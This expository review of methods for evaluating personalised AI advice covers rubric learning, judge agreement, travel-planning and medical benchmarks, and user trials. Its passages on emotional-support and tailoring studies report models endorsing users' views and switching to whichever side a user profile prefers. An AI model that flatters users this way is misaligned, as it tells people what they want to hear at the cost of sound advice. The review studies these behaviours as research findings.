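Marks for whole tasks can hide errors on the personal criteria. A grader who is too generous about whether a reply respects the user's budget, and too strict about whether it includes a phone number, could still give the right total. Separate agreement figures for the personal criteria would reveal these errors. The check also tested how people and the model apply a rubric, not whether the rubric captures what its owner wants.

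### Rubrics learned from past writing

In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that outside raters can't see a user's true preferences, and try to infer them from what the user has written. Their three-step method, PARL, starts with a set of writing tasks and the user's own text for each.

1. A language model reads some of the texts and proposes yes-or-no criteria, each about a single trait, such as "Mentions a fault before any praise".
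2. An automated check tests every criterion against those texts and, at the strictest setting, keeps only criteria that all of them meet.
3. In training, the model learns to write criteria that separate the user's real text from other models' imitations.

The output is a rubric for that user, and a new text's score S is the share of criteria it meets. The reward in the third step depends on a product with one term for each imitation:

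Γ = product of σ(κ × (S of the user's text − S of the imitation)).

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the user's text outscores the imitation by more. κ sets how quickly it rises. Suppose κ is 10, the user's text scores 0.9, and two imitations score 0.7 and 0.9. The terms are σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(0) = 0.50, so Γ is 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.44. An imitation that ties with the user's text halves the reward, which pushes the model towards criteria that imitations fail.

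Qiu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of text. The table shows how many texts met every criterion in the user's rubric, for one of the method's two main versions.

| Kind of text | User's own | Best imitation | Generic model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The rubrics easily distinguish a user's writing from generic text but barely from good imitations, some of which may be very close to the user's own writing. The third step was still essential, because when the researchers rewarded rubrics only for fitting the user's text, almost every Amazon review passed, regardless of who or what wrote it.

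Advice raises a different problem, because good advice needn't resemble anything the user has written or done. A rubric learned from Owen's messages might reward short sentences without jargon, which would improve the wording. But if he has taken out payday loans, a rubric learned from his choices could reward a reply for suggesting another.

### Stated preferences and invented users

*PREF* (Fu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) grades an answer to a question using the user's profile or stated preferences. A language model first writes a general checklist for the question, without using information about the user. It then reorders or reweights the checklist to suit the user, adding any important items that are missing. Finally, it scores the answer against this personal checklist, which people can read to see why the answer got its score.

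Fu and colleagues tested this on 200 questions, each with four possible answers, only one of which suited the user. In one example, someone who dislikes fish asks for a Japanese dish. Without any reminder of the user's preference, Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, chose correctly 27% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. A one-sentence reminder to consider the preference raised this to 84%, and the full method reached 92%, so most of the gain came from the reminder. With another model, GPT-4.1 mini, the second stage added an average of less than one item per question to a general checklist of about ten. About a quarter of the additions were things to avoid, which a general checklist can't anticipate.

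PREF's rule that fitting the user must never excuse a factual error is sensible but not sufficient for Owen. If he says he hates being in debt, the second stage might move "Clears the card quickly" to the top of the list and "Leaves cash for an emergency" to the bottom. A reply that recommends using all his money to pay off the card could then score well without any factual errors, so his rent money would still need to be a hard constraint.

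*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested models with invented users who had hidden preferences about how a model should explain things, such as how much jargon or reassurance to include. It took problems from existing tests and paired each with several of these users. For every pair, a language model picked the attributes that mattered, gave each a preferred value and a weight, and wrote a rubric for scoring it from 1 to 5. The model under test could question a simulated user for up to five turns before answering. The alignment score is the weighted average of the attribute scores. For example, an answer that scores 5 on plain language (weight 0.6) and 2 on reassurance (weight 0.4) gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8.

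Li and colleagues compared this with the score of a generic answer and the score of an answer written with the full list of preferences:

normalised score = 100 × (after questions − generic) / (full list − generic).

If the generic answer scores 3.0, the full list gives 4.0 and the model reaches only 2.8 after asking questions, the normalised score is −20, because trying to personalise the answer has made it fit worse. This happened in 61 of 210 combinations of model and task (29.0%), across 21 models from 2025 and earlier. The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to give answers that fit the user better. The share of correct answers also fell, from 65.2% for generic answers to 61.8% with the full list and 60.1% after questions.

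A test of personalisation needs a generic answer for comparison, since a model may do better without personalising. Personas make such tests easy to run, and their preferences are known exactly. But a persona has only the preferences the language model wrote, and there is no real user to point out where the rubric gets them wrong. People did not fully agree even about which attributes were relevant (Fleiss' kappa 0.463). The test also covers only how to explain an answer, so it would measure whether Owen got the tone he likes, but not whether he got the right plan.

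### Mentioning a fact and using it

The reply "Because your shifts change every week and your daughter is often ill, I'd put the whole £1,500 towards your card" sounds personal, but it gives Owen the same advice that suits Ruth. A grader who looks for personal details could give it a high mark.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *LUNAR*, use a swap test to catch such replies. The judge, GPT-5.1, imagines replacing the user's data with another person's. If the recommendation would stay the same, the advice was generic. The scale for depth of personalisation runs from 1 to 5:

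- A wrong, irrelevant or harmful answer scores 1, and a sound answer that could go to anyone scores 2.
- An answer that mentions the user's data but gives advice that survives the swap scores 3.
- An answer whose advice would have to change scores 4, or 5 if it combines several facts to work out an unstated need.

In one example, a traveller asks for boarding tips two hours before a flight. The records show she has just bought sunscreen spray at the airport and spent the night in a child-themed family room. A generic list of tips scored 2, while a reply that warned about the limit on sprays, covered travelling with children and stressed that time was short scored 5.

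LUNAR has 300 questions from 150 synthetic users, each with 12 weeks of app records. Without the records, the 19 models averaged between 1.81 and 2.27 for coverage and depth combined. With all the records, the best model, Gemini Flash, scored 3.90. More personal answers were often more intrusive, although six models, including Kimi K2.6, gave answers that were both personal and fairly discreet. On 40 responses, the judge's rankings for personalisation agreed with those of human annotators 76.6% of the time.

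The swap is hypothetical, so the judge has to guess what the model would have recommended to someone else. Testers could instead give the model another user's records and compare the two recommendations, but the result would depend on whose records they chose. Advice to keep £1,000 back would not change if they swapped Owen's records for those of another parent with irregular shifts, even though it fits both parents. Some excellent advice should stay the same whoever the user is, such as telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. The test detects whether advice is generic, which is a fault only when the user's circumstances should have changed it.

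A reply can also match a person's history by luck. In *PRAGMA*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave models long conversation histories from 100 invented users and scored each reply separately for consistency with the user's history and for explicit support from the relevant conversations. On questions about a user's past experiences, GPT-5-mini's replies were consistent 41% of the time even when it hadn't seen the history. On questions about how a user had changed over time, replies written with the full history were consistent in 70% of cases but had explicit support in only 8%. Some of those replies may have used the right facts without mentioning them, but a single score for fit would have hidden the difference between consistency and explicit support.

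Some questions in PRAGMA contained a false memory, such as a user mixing up two past events and asking for advice on that basis. GPT-5-mini's replies met the standard for consistency in only 1% of these cases when it had the full history, and in 12% when it had a summary of the relevant events. A grader who trusts the user's latest message over their history would also miss these errors.

### What users like and what experts notice

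If users can be wrong about their own past, they may also misjudge a reply. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied this in emotional support. They had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post with no special instructions, then as a close friend and as a therapist. They measured three behaviours in the replies: soothing, which comforts the user; reframing, which offers another way to see the situation; and endorsing, which agrees with the user's view of what happened or who is to blame.

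Two clinically trained annotators rated 60 of the replies. Ninety-four American adults without clinical training also rated replies from the same pool, about three per reply. The last column shows how often most of the lay raters noticed a behaviour that both experts had marked as present.

| Behaviour | Agreement between experts (kappa) | Agreement between lay raters (ICC) | Noticed by lay raters |
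| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |

The friend's replies endorsed the user's view more and reframed it less than the therapist's did, but lay raters found both about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). A developer relying on these ratings would see little reason to prefer either style.

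The evidence that lay raters have a particular blind spot for endorsement is weaker. The 60% figure is 18 of 30 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 75%, so it isn't clearly lower than the 67% for reframing. The experts' agreement on endorsement was only 0.40, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone has treated the user unfairly. They didn't measure harm, and their lay raters judged replies to strangers rather than to themselves.

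In *COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), real users judged replies about their own lives. The replies came from a Dutch diary app for people living with the effects of cancer. The app combines users' records of sleep, mood and activity with information from a cancer website. Nineteen users each rated one reply, six cancer information specialists rated 50, and two developers checked ten in detail.

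Users rated the tone 4.32 out of 5, while the specialists rated it 3.73. Users also tended to agree that they would follow the tips (3.90 on average). But the developers found that only 79% of the claims about users' data matched the data, and they couldn't trace 22% of the statements drawing on medical information to the website. Ng and colleagues say the untraceable statements were not harmful. Each group rated a different set of replies, so the figures don't show that any user overlooked an error. The evaluation still needed both groups, the developers to check the claims and the users to judge the fit and whether the tone felt right to someone recovering from cancer.

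### How tailoring can narrow the choices

Users also can't easily judge what a reply has left out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured omissions by pairing 50 personas with 100 open-ended requests for advice. They pooled everything the models suggested for a request across all the personas, which gave about 20 options, and marked which ones would be useful to each persona. They then calculated

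useful-item recall = useful options in the reply / all options useful to that persona.

If ten options would be useful to Owen and a reply includes four of them, its recall is 40%. GPT-5.4's average recall was 87.4% without a profile and 34.2% with one. Adding a profile lowered recall in all 13 models, by 27 to 53 percentage points. Asking a model to consider first whether it needed the personal information helped only a little. GPT-5.4 mini's recall, for example, rose from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% when it had no personal information.

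A response with low recall can still be good, because a clear recommendation can be more useful than a long list, as with Ruth's two repayment plans. Language models helped decide which options were useful, although human annotators agreed with about 84% of those decisions.

More worryingly, omissions varied with attributes such as age, gender and physical health. For each attribute, Wang and colleagues took the rate at which models left out a useful option for people with that attribute and subtracted the rate for everyone else. Suppose retraining would be equally useful to everyone in a test, but a model leaves it out for 60% of people over 50 and 20% of younger people. Users wouldn't notice this 40-point difference because each sees only one reply, and a grader who marks one reply at a time would miss it too.

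Models also tend to side with what a profile says the user prefers. When Wang and colleagues reversed the stated preference in one experiment, 94.8% of the replies switched sides. A score that rewards agreement with the user's preferences would count these switches as successes. Wang and colleagues say that such changes aren't always harmful. Matching a user's emotional state, for instance, may be welcome in a conversation about grief but out of place in an answer to a factual question.

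### Adults as judges of their own interests

Many people would object to handing the grading to experts on the basis of these findings, because they believe competent adults are the best judges of their own interests. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and have the most at stake in their own well-being. Experts also bring their own values, as the case of the 84-year-old man with cancer showed. If developers trained models on expert ratings alone, millions of people could receive advice that reflects how a small professional group weighs money, risk and time.

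The objection is strongest for choices about what to aim for. Owen may decide that clearing the debt sooner is worth some risk, or that a cash reserve is worth more to him than £25 a month. An adviser who marks either choice as a mistake is imposing a preference. The objection is much weaker for facts that the user can't check. A user may like a reply that gives the wrong interest rate or leaves out an option they might have preferred. The objection is also weaker when the user is a child or may have impaired judgement. Aisha, the 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, might give the weight-loss plan a high rating.

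LifeVal's design partly accepts these limits. Yang and colleagues let users set the standard, but only users who had done the task several times and lived with the results. Someone facing a first mortgage or a new diagnosis has no such experience, and those are often the moments when people most want advice. (Whether highly rated advice leaves people better off is the subject of a later section.)

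A grader can sometimes separate a preference from a mistake by supplying the missing information and asking again. Suppose Owen prefers the reply that puts everything towards the card. The grader could point out that he would have no money for the rent the next time his daughter is ill. If he changes his mind, he had overlooked this risk in his first rating, and the rubric should penalise replies that leave it out. If he says his sister has already promised to cover the rent, the grader was missing a relevant fact, and paying the card first may be good advice for him.

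## Plans carried out over weeks or years

Suppose Owen decides that he does need some cash and asks the model for a plan for the coming year. The model suggests keeping £1,000 in savings, putting £500 towards the card now and paying off another £150 a month. Under this plan, if his daughter falls ill, he would pay only the minimum on the card, live on the savings, and rebuild them before paying extra again.

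This plan is harder to grade than a single recommendation because its steps depend on each other. If £150 a month is more than Owen can spare, he will dip into his savings to pay it, and the reserve will be gone when he needs it. His hours, his rent and his daughter's health may also change during the year. The grader marks the plan on the first day and will probably never find out how it went. (LifeVal's task writers, who had lived with the results of their own tasks for more than a year, are an exception.)

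A program can still check part of such a plan on the first day, for example whether the monthly payments fit Owen's income. Researchers have developed this kind of checking furthest for holiday plans, because flights and hotels have fixed prices and times.

### Constraints that a program can check

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for these tests with 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The model being tested searches a fixed database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and writes a day-by-day plan. GPT-4 Turbo then converts the plan into a standard format, and a program checks it against two sets of constraints.

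The hard constraints come from the request. They cover the budget, the type of room, house rules such as "no pets", the cuisine and the means of transport. The eight common-sense constraints apply to every trip, although no traveller would think to state them. A plan must

- use only places and transport that exist in the database
- leave out nothing essential, such as a night's accommodation
- keep each day's activities in that day's city
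- follow a sensible route between cities
- never repeat a restaurant
- never repeat an attraction
- avoid conflicting transport, such as flying one leg and driving one's own car on the next
- respect each property's minimum stay.

For every request, graduate students wrote a plan that met all the constraints, so the task was always possible. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the full version of the test, met 63.3% of the common-sense constraints. But only 2.0% of its plans met all eight of these, and only 0.6% of its plans met the hard constraints as well.

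The large gap comes from two ways of counting:

constraint-level pass rate = constraints met / constraints checked

plan-level pass rate = plans that meet every constraint / all plans

Suppose a model writes ten plans, each with ten constraints, and every plan meets nine of them. The constraint-level rate is 90%, because the model has met 90 of 100 constraints. The plan-level rate is 0%, because no plan meets all ten. If all ten missed constraints were in the same plan, both rates would be 90%. If each constraint had an independent 90% chance of being met, about 35% of plans (0.9 to the power of 10) would meet all ten.

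The plan-level rate is usually closer to what a traveller cares about, since one missing flight can ruin a trip. But a plan also fails on this measure if it sends someone to the same restaurant twice, which some travellers would enjoy. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people differ on what counts as common sense and that the list reflects their own consensus.

### Where models stand

TravelPlanner is still hard for a model that has to search for the information and write one plan without help. According to *Behavior2Trip* (2026), GPT-4.1 met 75.1% of the common-sense constraints but passed every check on only 1.5% of requests. A much smaller model trained for travel planning did so on 9.0%.

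The task becomes easy when the model can use the checking program while it works. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) supplied the necessary travel information with each request. In a single attempt, Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded on 5.6% of requests and o1-preview on 11.7%. The researchers then had Gemini 1.5 Flash write a batch of plans, ran the checker on them, and gave the model the list of violations so that it could combine and repair the best plans. With up to 800 plans per request, this method succeeded on 95.6% of requests, compared with 55.6% for 800 independent attempts without feedback. Passing the remaining requests to the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the success rate from 95.6% to 100%.

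A low score on TravelPlanner may therefore reflect the lack of a checker as much as a lack of planning ability. A developer could write a checker for the arithmetic in Owen's plan, but not for whether he will keep up the payments.

Newer tests have tighter schedules and more detailed requests. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to plan every minute of a trip, including journeys across town. GPT-5.2, the best model in January 2026, fully satisfied about seven of the eight groups of common-sense checks on average and met all of the user's personal requirements in 83.3% of cases. The average of the two scores is 85.8%, but only 35.0% of its plans were completely correct. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the database for each request until exactly one best plan existed, which avoids equally good answers but makes the test less realistic.

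*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test, giving 15 models 533 possible trips and 267 impossible ones. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 had the best result, with a perfect plan for 46.2% of the possible trips, while the median model managed 6.6%. GPT-5.6 was much better at recognising impossible requests, and correctly identified the reason, such as a budget below the lowest possible cost, for 97.0% of them.

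Judging whether a trip is feasible is evidently easier than planning it. In *LiveGeo* (November 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 97.1% for judging feasibility, but about 19% to 21% on most checks of the routes they planned.

### Feasible plans that nobody would enjoy

Most of GPT-5.6's failures on TREK concerned needs the traveller had not stated. TREK has a fixed list of suitable facilities for each of 13 types of traveller, such as "with children" or "elderly travelers", and a program looks for these facilities in the records of the model's bookings. GPT-5.6 passed this check on 46.3% of the tasks it applied to, and every other check on at least 86.7%.

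For every possible trip, Qi and colleagues supply a reference plan that earns full marks, which shows that full marks are achievable. They conclude that any lower score is the model's fault, but a particular family may not need any facility on the list, and a model could fail by choosing a hotel that suits the family for some other reason.

A trip plan can include all the right facilities and still be exhausting. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 153 conversations with invented travellers, and used two methods to score how well the plans met the travellers' preferences. The first is a set of rules, each worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points. For someone who wants a relaxed trip, a plan scores 1 if its busiest day has up to three attractions, 0.5 if it has four, and 0 if it has five or more. Other rules cover things such as early starts, late finishes, expensive meals and the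 traveller's interests. The program averages the rule scores within each of four groups, such as comfort and pace, and then averages the scores of the groups that apply.

Suppose only three of the pace rules apply to a plan. Its busiest day has four attractions (0.5), its earliest start is 07:30 (0.5) and its latest finish is 22:30 (0), so it scores 0.33 for comfort and pace. If it gets full marks for budget and for interests, its overall score is (0.33 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.78, which is fairly high for a trip that could exhaust the traveller. Averaging by group stops the many pace rules from dominating the score, but it also lets strengths in other groups, such as good restaurants, make up for a lack of rest.

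For the second score, four language models simulate the trip from the traveller's point of view, one activity at a time. Each model rates physical comfort, weather and crowds, the schedule, the cost and the fit to preferences from 1 to 5. The final score is the median of the four models' results, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote the most feasible plans and met about 90% of the hard constraints. But it scored only 0.39 for comfort and pace, and 99% of its valid plans had a pacing problem, such as too little rest. The simulated traveller scored it 0.51, equivalent to about 3 out of 5.

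The rules give better evidence of tiring plans than the simulated traveller does. All 18 models scored between 0.476 and 0.518 with the simulated traveller, a range of less than 0.2 points on the five-point scale. Either every model writes equally tiring plans or the judges give almost every plan a middling mark. The judges ranked the models fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.65. People who checked a sample of the judges' scores and reasons found 93.0% of them consistent with the plan, the profile and the marking scale. But nobody took the trips, and Chen and colleagues say tests with real people are still needed.

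When a plan is for a group, the scorer must also decide whose preferences count. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) gives 2 points for satisfying a strong preference and 1 for a weak one, and deducts the same amounts for violating them. It also deducts K − 1 points for splitting the party into K groups. Suppose three friends have a free afternoon. Two strongly prefer the museum, and the third weakly prefers the beach. Going to the museum together scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Sending the third friend to the beach alone scores 2 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 4. Under this scoring, a weak preference is enough to justify an afternoon alone. Many friends would disagree, so the weights depend on a judgement about holidays that a program can't check.

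### Scoring a revised plan

A traveller may change their mind after accepting a plan, or an airline may cancel a flight. Trip+ scores the model's revised plan with two fractions. Request fulfilment is the share of new requirements that the revised plan meets, and intent preservation is the share of earlier requirements still in force that it continues to meet. If a traveller adds two requirements to eight existing ones, and the new plan meets both additions but only six of the original eight, it scores 100% for request fulfilment and 75% for intent preservation. A single combined score of 80% would not show that both unmet requirements were among the original eight.

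Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 74% for request fulfilment and 77% for preservation. When bad weather or a closure disrupted the trip, it chose the right type of response, such as a new plan or a question, 90% of the time, but its request fulfilment fell to 60%.

These fractions don't measure how much of the old plan the model threw away. If a museum closes, Owen would rather not cancel the hotel and hire car he has already booked. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of dealing with a cancelled flight, a full hotel or a closed attraction. The comparison used 375 trips that a planner could still rescue and 125 that it could not. For those 125, the correct response was to recognise the conflict. The table gives the results for methods using Gemini 3.8 Flash and for an older type of planning program that uses no language model. The last two columns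 cover only successful repairs.

| Method | Handled correctly | Average changes | Share of old plan kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini reads the request and a solver makes a new plan | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Planning program repairs the old plan | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Gemini edits the old plan | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% |

The first two methods differ by one case in 500, so a test that counted only valid plans would score them almost equally. A traveller would almost certainly prefer the second. Yuan and colleagues put validity first, so keeping the old bookings does not make up for an invalid plan.

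### Treatment over several visits

No program can check whether a doctor should change a patient's treatment, so experts have to judge. The most detailed study of this kind, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), tested AMIE, a Google research system that talks to patients and plans their care. It compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors from India and Canada on 100 invented cases, with trained actors playing the patients. Each actor had three text-chat appointments with AMIE and three with a doctor for the same case, without knowing which was which. Symptoms changed and test results arrived between appointments.

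Ten specialists graded the conversations and the written plans, also without knowing who had produced them. They used 15 measures of plan quality, of which nine were yes-or-no questions and the rest were scales of four or five points. The researchers counted the top two points on each scale as favourable. The table shows the share of cases rated favourably.

| Measure and visit | AMIE | Doctors |
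| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan appropriate overall, first visit | 88% | 74% |
| Treatment appropriate, second visit | 85% | 71% |
| Treatment precise enough, first visit | 94% | 67% |
| Treatment precise enough, third visit | 91% | 70% |
| Avoids inappropriate tests, second visit | 79% | 83% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The doctors matched AMIE on overall appropriateness at the later visits, but AMIE still scored higher on precision. On a scale from "poor" to "excellent", the specialists and the actors also rated aspects of how AMIE and the doctors managed the case, such as monitoring the patient and adjusting the plan. In a typical comparison, AMIE did better in 42% of cases, the doctor did better in 8%, and the other half were tied or lacked a rating.

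Several features of the study probably favoured AMIE. The case writers based each case on published treatment guidelines, and the researchers had built AMIE to search and cite such guidelines. The doctors could search the same collection of guidelines, but much of it was British and none of them practised in Britain. They also had to type out their plans, which may explain why they left out doses and other details. However, appointments were usually only a day or two apart, which made it easier for the doctors to remember the patient.

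The paper's main text gives no figure for how well the specialists agreed, so a reader can't tell how much the ratings depend on who graded each case. Palepu and colleagues say they still need to show that their scale for rating case management is reliable.

A more basic limitation is that the case writers decided in advance how each patient would respond to treatment, so a poor choice at the first visit apparently could not make the patient worse at the second. The study therefore tested whether AMIE could adjust a plan to new information, but not whether its plan would have led to better outcomes for the patient.

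### A health coach

The Personal Health Agent, also from Google, deals with longer-term goals such as better sleep or fitness. It combines three programs, one to analyse data from a fitness tracker, one to apply medical knowledge and one to act as a coach. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) evaluated the programs separately and together in ten studies, which took about 1,100 hours of human work.

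Data scientists judged the plans for analysing a user's data, five doctors judged the interpretation of health records, and health coaches and ordinary users judged the coaching. To evaluate the complete system, 20 users and five coaches rated conversations about health goals with three versions of the system, based on 50 user profiles. The users' 3,000 ratings took 500 hours, and the coaches' 750 ratings took 270 hours, or about 22 minutes each. Heydari and colleagues conclude that each specialised part had an advantage and that the complete system shows promise for real use.

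All ten studies graded analyses, answers or conversations, and none followed people while they carried out a plan. A programme of six workouts a week could get excellent ratings from every rater and still fail because the user stops going in the third week.

### Good decisions with bad results

Following people would show what happened to them, but a single result is weak evidence about a plan. Keeping £1,000 in savings instead of putting it towards the card costs Owen about £200 a year in interest. Suppose that without this reserve, each of his daughter's bad spells would cost him £200 in late fees and loan charges. If she usually has three a year, and he can top up his savings between them, the reserve saves him about £600 a year, clearly more than the interest.

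But in a lucky year she may have no bad spells, and Owen would end the year £200 worse off than if he had put everything towards the card. The reserve was still the right decision given what he knew in January, just as buying house insurance isn't a mistake if the house doesn't burn down. A grader who looked only at his bank balance in December would give the better plan a lower score.

A small calculation shows how little one result can settle. Suppose 20% of people in Owen's position fall behind on their rent under a sound plan, and 40% do so under a poor one. A grader initially thinks that a plan is equally likely to be sound or poor. If Owen falls behind, the probability that his plan was poor rises to

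0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 67%.

If he keeps up with the rent, it falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8) = 43%. Either way, the grader is still far from sure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two plans, a study would need about 80 people on each. (The next section covers trials with real users.)

### Choosing a standard

When such a trial is impossible, testers can ask experts to judge the plan on the day the model writes it, using only the facts available then. This keeps luck out of the score. The main flaw of this method is that the experts' expectations may be wrong, and nothing in the grading will correct them. If coaches overestimate how much exercise people will keep up, they will approve programmes that most users abandon, even if the coaches all agree.

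Experts can instead review the plan in hindsight. The specialists in the AMIE study came close to this, since they rated each visit separately but could see all three. Hindsight can reveal a real mistake, such as a test that the doctor should have ordered at the first visit, but it can also make a reasonable decision look careless. A specialist who knows that the third visit reveals a rare disease may mark down the first plan for missing it, although nothing at the time suggested it. This bias may have affected AMIE and the doctors about equally, because both saw the same patients, so the comparison between them is probably more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. To guard against this bias, experts could mark each visit before they see the next.

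Testers can check a plan against past records instead of waiting for events to happen. A tester could take a family's bank statements for an earlier year, show the model only January, and calculate whether its budget would have covered the bills that followed. This works fairly well for a bill such as a boiler repair, because the boiler would have broken whatever the budget. It works much less well for medicine, because a record contains only the result of the treatment the patient received, not what would have happened with a different drug chosen by the model. If the model agrees with the doctor in 700 of 1,000 records, the other 300 provide no direct evidence about the model's choices, although they are the cases that could show whether it is better or worse than the doctor. The model's training data may also describe the events being tested. A test of mortgage advice using records from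 2021 would be unfair if that data covered the rise in interest rates that followed.

Scoring revisions, as Trip+ does, suits long plans because nobody can foresee everything on the first day. The tester can also invent the new facts, so the result is immediate. The main flaw is that someone has to decide which parts of the old plan to keep, when the right answer may be to start again. Suppose Owen finds a permanent job with sick pay that covers time off to look after his daughter. Most of his £1,000 could now go towards the card. A score that rewards keeping the old plan would favour a model that left the money in savings, and Owen would go on paying 24% on a debt he could have reduced.

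## Whether high scores predict better outcomes for users

Suppose model A scores 90% on a rubric for money advice and model B scores 80%. The scores are a good reason to choose A only if people in Owen's position end up better off with it. For that to happen, the user has to tell the model the facts that matter, the model has to advise as well in a real conversation as it did in the test, and the user has to understand the advice and act on it.

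Suppose A gives good advice 90% of the time and B 80%, as in testing, but only when the user supplies the key facts. If half of users supply those facts, and 60% of the people who get good advice follow it, A helps 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27% of its users and B helps 24%, so A's lead shrinks from ten points to three. But if B asks better questions, so that 70% of its users supply the facts, it helps 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 34% and is the better choice. A test that gives both models the complete facts does not measure how well they ask for them.

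### Medical advice in the hands of the public

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised study at the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if they had the symptoms at home. Participants chose a healthcare service on a five-point scale, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

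The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers, with at most two per person. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly.

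| Model | Right service, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, in conversations with participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In their final answers, participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. No model group differed significantly from the control group in choosing a service, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

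Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later. This helps explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario.

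The second loss, from model to user, was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random. Some advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

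Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions and found that the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20% of the participants using it succeeded.

The study tested only three models, so it can't settle whether a better model generally leads to better decisions. But GPT-4o beat Llama 3 by 16 points at choosing the service when the models worked alone. With 600 answers for each model, the study would very likely have detected a gap that large between their users.

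The experiment ran between August and October 2024, so all three models are now several generations old. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly, but nobody seems to have repeated the study with them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

### Getting the facts out of the user

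A model can reduce the first loss by interviewing the user. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, as most chatbots do. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash without special instructions on how to conduct the conversation. The other four asked a series of questions, and their accuracy was 27.57% higher on average. An answer counted as accurate if the right condition was among the five the system listed as most likely.

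Unlike participants in the Oxford study, these people had real symptoms. However, only 1,228 of them reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider that the researchers could check the list against. The study measured the accuracy of the list, but not whether users understood it or sought the right care, so it doesn't address the larger loss in the Oxford study.

Another approach is to teach the user. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), 2,113 people in China consulted a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini. About half, chosen at random, first had access to short video lessons on topics such as how to start a consultation. Evaluators judged from the conversations how well people understood their health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The trial is good evidence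 for the lessons, but it can't show whether the chatbot itself helped, because everyone used it.

Google has also tested AMIE on real patients, after earlier tests with actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 people chatted with it before an urgent care appointment. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and the supervisors watching the chats never had to stop one. But the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether these patients did better than they would have without AMIE.

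### Following advice and feeling better

People may also follow good advice without benefiting much. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth, the control, talked about hobbies or interests. Across the eight groups, the model's instructions varied in how much they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether they included personal information about the user.

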